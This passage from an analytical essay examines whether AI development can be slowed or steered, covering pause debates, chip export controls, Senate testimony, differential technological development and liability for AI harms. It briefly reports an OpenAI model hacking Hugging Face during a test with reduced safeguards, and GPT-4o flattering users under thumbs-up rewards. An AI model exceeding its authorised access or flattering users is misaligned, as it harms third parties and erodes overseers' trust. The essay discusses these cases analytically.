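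Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would still oppose a pause that bound every country and company. The request is fair because only the first objection is a version of the steering claim, while the second is a preference that could affect the first. Someone who doesn't want a pause has little reason to look hard for a way to achieve one.

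### What slowing down would cost

The most direct harm of a slowdown is that AI's benefits would arrive later. Amodei, who started out as a biologist, entered the field because he thought AI would speed up the search for treatments. Rodriguez replies that people could still use existing models during a slowdown, and that science and business are far from exhausting them. That would reduce the harm, but if only a better model could find a certain cure, some patients would die waiting for it. Supporters of a slowdown have to argue that the danger it averts is worse than the harm of delay.

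Trump objected that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American example. Chinese laboratories train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work.

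The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on what kind it is. If American companies kept building models but held each one back for six more months of safety tests, Chinese companies would wait longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. If American companies had to use less computing, they would lose part of their lead, but probably less than one might expect. Forethought's figures imply that effective computing grows twelvefold a year, so it doubles in just over three months. A company that gave up half its computing would therefore fall about three months behind, if its researchers kept finding better methods at the same rate with fewer chips for experiments.

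ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without an agreement with China and stay ahead. This is an estimate about an industry that publishes little, and a long slowdown could use up a half-year lead. But the estimate weakens the argument that competition with China leaves Americans no choice.

### Chips as a point of control

China is also short of advanced chips, partly because of American policy. Chips are easier to control than software or ideas, because a leading model needs many thousands of them and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments acting together could therefore decide how many advanced chips a country can buy and find out where most of them go.

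Governments could use this control to slow AI progress. Rodriguez describes a cap on the computing that any company may use to train a single model, which would rise slowly. Unlike a test for dangerous abilities, the cap would take effect before a dangerous model exists. But it would not directly limit what a model can do. If methods keep improving at the rate Forethought cites, a model that needs nine times the permitted computing today would fit under the same cap in two years. To slow progress for long, officials would have to hold the cap steady or lower it, while companies complained that their chips were idle.

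Export controls have a different weakness, since smugglers have taken American chips to China. Amodei supports three bills meant to tighten control over chips. One is the Chip Security Act, and the version senators introduced in 2025 would have required a way to check where exported chips are. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chip industry, so they may become less effective over time. And they need continued cooperation from the governments of countries whose companies earn a great deal from selling chips and chipmaking machines.

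None of the limits Amodei proposes will bind all American companies unless Congress passes a law. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez, but federal legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill on AI. Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

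## What changes if people do steer AI

Whether Congress passes a law to slow AI down depends partly on whether its members believe that AI can be slowed. A senator who thinks AI will arrive on the same date however she votes has little reason to fight over a bill. The belief that nobody steers AI could therefore affect what happens even if it is false.

### The genie in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this belief in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio. She picked out statements, grouped them by theme, and noted what the speakers took for granted. Three beliefs came up often: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that the American companies building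 it serve American values. She reports that ten of sixteen witnesses represented the technology industry, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21.

Leach thinks the belief in inevitability led senators to dismiss a pause. Her main evidence is a remark by Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. He said some experts had called for a pause, but "I don't think it's going to happen", because the industry was in a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. This is one senator, and his reason has little to do with technology following its own course, since people drive a gold rush and Congress could supply the missing rules. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence. Altman had asked for a licensing agency at the first hearing. So Leach goes too far when she says that neither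 man would consider limiting the companies' power.

She also suggests that senators adopted the industry's way of talking, and quotes an Nvidia executive, William Dally, who told them that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". But Cory Booker, the senator she quotes using the same image, used it four months before Dally did. Her best point is that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. A company can believe both if it means that strict American rules would only move the work to another country. But then its argument is about competition with China, and senators could ask for evidence about that.

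Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed a public letter calling for a pause, told the senators that success could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". The pull he described depends on people wanting the money.

### Racing towards what everyone expects

The belief may have more effect on the people who build AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that those who expect AI to transform the world soon are under immense pressure to build it first. They write that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This would be another of MacKenzie's self-validating beliefs.

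Fisher and Severini support this by tracing the history of the idea, and they don't examine anyone's decision to race. Their argument also combines several beliefs a government might hold: that human-level AI is possible, that the first country to build it will gain a great deal, and that a rival will build it regardless. Only the third is about inevitability, but it makes a large difference. A government that puts the chance of a rival building it at 95 per cent will think its own restraint achieves almost nothing. At 30 per cent, restraint would look much more useful, though the technology would be the same.

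Fear of a German atomic bomb persuaded many scientists to work on an American one. By late 1944 American intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project on moral grounds before the war ended. Belief in a race had helped start the work, but once the laboratories, budgets and careers existed, the work could continue without it. Persuading today's AI executives that their rivals could stop might therefore have less effect than it would have had ten years ago.

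In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven technology executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Marc Andreessen. He labelled individual sentences by the attitude to technology they expressed. In ten of the texts, the author promised an almost utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Five of the seven authors expressed more faith in technology in their later text than in their earlier one.

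These numbers are less informative about inevitability than they seem, because Pérez-Urbina used one label for sentences that call technology the essential, the primary or the inevitable cause of progress. Someone can say that vaccines did more than anything else to lengthen lives without saying that they were bound to be invented. He also found texts by Amodei and by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that explicitly deny that technology brings progress by itself. The same person may write differently for a government summit and for investors, so two texts are weak evidence of a change of mind.

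### What an experiment can add

Like Oldenburg and Papyshev's study of three manifestos, these studies show what people wrote or said, but not what their words caused. Senators may think AI is inevitable because executives told them so, or because they, like everyone else, saw ChatGPT spread quickly. They may also say it to excuse a decision made for other reasons, such as not wanting to upset a large employer. The transcript would be the same in all three cases. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that his method cannot measure effects on society.

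An experiment can show a message's effect because researchers decide at random who receives it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. The forecasts hardly changed what people wanted the government to do. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed the most believable.

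Other messages do affect opinions about policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation. But neither experiment tested the effect of saying that AI is inevitable. To test that, researchers would have to tell one group that nobody can stop AI and another that its pace depends on law, then ask both whether they would support a limit.

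Surveys suggest that the public is not very fatalistic about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), Aguirre's group, reported that most Americans expect companies to develop superhuman AI eventually, but nearly three quarters want development to be slow and heavily regulated. The group campaigns for such limits, and people can expect superhuman AI without thinking that nobody can prevent it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop asking for rules once they expect AI to arrive.

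### Choosing the order of inventions

At the first Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress for rules on particular uses of AI, while "not regulating the technology itself". If people set the direction of development, lawmakers can also decide which kinds of AI to encourage or delay, and which should come first.

The main proposal for steering AI is differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and delaying those that endanger them. Nick Bostrom named it, but the practice is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds it among the Mohists, a Chinese school of thought from more than two thousand years ago. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, so that wars of conquest would no longer be worthwhile.

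A simple calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives *g* years before the protection against it, and that in each of those years the chance of a disaster is *h*. The chance of at least one disaster before the protection arrives is

1 − (1 − h)^g

If *g* is ten years and *h* is 2 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent. If governments delay the dangerous technology by three years and bring the protection forward by four, the gap shrinks to three years and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Delaying both by five years leaves the chance at 18 per cent. In this calculation, a general slowdown helps only if work on the protection continues in the meantime, so it matters what Anthropic's engineers do during the company's six-week delay.

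Bostrom's completion conjecture leaves the order of inventions open, and Sandberg points out that vaccines didn't have to come after long sea voyages. If Europeans had had vaccines before they crossed the Atlantic, they could have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas. A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant, or defend people against it, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. It can also replace the dangerous technology, as wind turbines can replace a coal plant.

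Delaying a technology is usually harder than speeding one up. Sandberg reviews many attempts and finds that a ban can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle, and few armies had wanted them much. Recreational drugs are easy to make in secret and many people want them, so they remain common after decades of prohibition. Leading AI models need huge data centres, which makes them easier to limit, but demand for them is high and no single authority governs all the companies that build them.

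All the bans Sandberg describes had gaps, and he expects somebody to develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide. He says this prediction "does not assume technological autonomy". Many people are involved, it is hard to get them all to change course at once, and any large group includes a few who will go ahead anyway. Steering can therefore be very difficult even though people make every decision.

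### Telling protection from danger

The United States has tried to speed up protection with the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, its defence department's research agency. Teams built programs that use AI to find and repair weaknesses in software without human help. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' programs found 54 weaknesses that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA required the finalists to publish their programs and offered further prizes for putting them to use in software that essential services rely on.

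The contest also illustrates the main objection to differential technological development, that nobody can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. An attacker only has to find a weakness, while a defender must also repair it, so the 11 planted weaknesses that the programs found but did not repair would have been useful only to an attacker. Even a repair may come too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that operators of essential services often leave software unrepaired for years, sometimes because they can't switch it off. The paper concludes that AI often favours attackers, in biology as well as in computing.

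A purely defensive technology can also be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if a rival is about to acquire a good defence, a leading military power might attack while it still has the advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that speeding up defence can be enough, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. A country that could stop missiles but not an engineered virus would still be in great danger.

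Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, reply that predicting a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable". Their example is low-emission energy, because governments knew the use of solar panels long before the panels were cheap. This modest answer is probably right, because a fund can do some good without sorting every invention correctly. It can avoid the doubtful cases or divide them, for example by paying more for repairing software than for finding its weaknesses. It can also let defenders use a program for some months before anyone publishes it. The objection is stronger against the other half of the proposal, because a government that wrongly delays a useful medicine harms patients who will never know that the medicine could have saved them.

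### Who answers for what an agent does

If AI systems come from particular people's decisions, those people should answer for more of what the systems do. The best-known argument against this comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He started from the common view that people are responsible only for outcomes they could foresee and had some control over. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict how it will behave, and if the owner ignores a manual explaining this, responsibility passes to the owner. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it runs. If it then injures somebody in a way that neither maker nor owner could have predicted or prevented, Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

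This argument doesn't necessarily excuse companies. Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, so armies should not use weapons if nobody can be responsible for the deaths they cause.

Critics of the responsibility gap answer that people can be to blame without having foreseen the details. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open can't predict whom the tiger will attack, but we would still blame the zoo. Similarly, people can be careless in deciding to release a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The philosopher Daniel Tigard adds that besides blaming people, we can hold them responsible by asking them to explain what happened, compensate the victims and change what they do. Peter Königs doubts that the remaining cases are a serious problem. If a machine causes harm even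 though everybody took proper care, the harm is an accident, and often nobody is to blame for an accident.

The critics have the better case on most of what agents do today. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, but its staff could foresee, without predicting the exact route, that a model being tested for hacking with reduced safeguards might hack something. The next company to run such a test will find it even harder to claim surprise. Matthias's argument is more convincing when hundreds of employees each made a small, reasonable decision, because then no individual may deserve much blame, though the law usually holds the company liable.

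Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for what their AI does. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a discount after his trip. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

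The blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for an automated system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators found that its engineers had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The driver was at fault, but Uber's decisions had made safety depend more on her attention.

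A European Union directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, moves some of this burden to companies. It treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. They still have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. This can be difficult with a system that nobody fully understands, but the directive lets courts presume a defect in some such cases.

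Liability can also change what companies do before any harm occurs. If a company would pay more in compensation than it gains by skipping a test, liability works like the fine in the game between two laboratories. But a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is therefore a good way to deal with faulty chatbots and break-ins, but governments would need to prevent larger disasters by other means, such as requiring approval before a launch.

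### Aligning companies as well as models

The GPT-4o update shows why alignment researchers need to study more than the model. If they had studied only the model, they would have missed OpenAI's choice of reward signals and its decision to launch despite some testers' doubts. They should also study how companies choose what to reward, who can stop a launch, and what users come to want after months with a chatbot.

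Ryan Lowe, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the use of thumbs-up ratings, works on a programme of this kind called full-stack alignment. He, Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and other colleagues set it out in 2025. They point out that an AI system can do what its company wants and still do harm, if the company's goals conflict with those of other people. They therefore want to align AI systems and institutions together. They propose "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons as well as their choices. A count of clicks shows that a user opened a chatbot forty times in a day, but a thick model would also try to represent whether she thinks those conversations are part of a good life or wants to break the habit.

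In 2024, Lowe and Edelman, with Oliver Klingefjord, published an OpenAI-funded experiment that gives an idea of how this might work. They asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about the values behind their answer, such as wanting the girl to think for herself or to talk to somebody she trusts. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another had become wiser, and the researchers combined the judgements into a map. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the result was fair even if it ranked another value above their own.

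This result is encouraging because Americans seldom agree on the subject. But it measures how people felt about a procedure and doesn't show that a company would follow the map if flattering users brought in more subscribers. The programme also proposes changes to markets and regulation, which are much harder to test on 500 people.

Who builds an AI system, and under what pressure, affects how likely it is to be misaligned. People who worry about extinction reply to all such research that a misaligned system is dangerous whoever built it. They are right about a finished system. A superhuman AI that pursues the wrong goal is just as dangerous if it came from a public laboratory that consulted every citizen as if it came from a greedy company.

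Suppose that current methods fail to align a powerful system 20 per cent of the time when developers apply them patiently, and 60 per cent of the time when they rush. If half of all projects rush, the overall failure rate is 40 per cent. If better laws and incentives reduced that share to one in ten, the failure rate would fall to 24 per cent. They could never bring it below 20 per cent, because the methods fail that often even when developers are patient, and only technical research can improve the methods. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, present methods would fail almost every time even when applied patiently, and reforming companies would help only if it led them to stop building such systems.

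### A course that people choose

People can also steer a technology into disaster. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. They knew alcohol worked too, but the company could patent the use of lead and not that of alcohol. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned it. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good grounds for prohibiting it, and sales resumed in 1926. Executives set the goal, chemists and refinery workers did the work, and drivers were pleased with their engines. Officials had a clear opportunity to stop it. Leaded petrol poisoned people all over the world, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021.

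Evidence that people steer AI doesn't show that a catastrophe is unlikely. Executives may misjudge a risk, and voters may choose a dangerous course for its promised benefits. A government with firm control over AI might use it against its own citizens. Leaded petrol did enormous harm, but people could still study the damage and change their minds. They might not be able to do so after the worst mistakes with AI.
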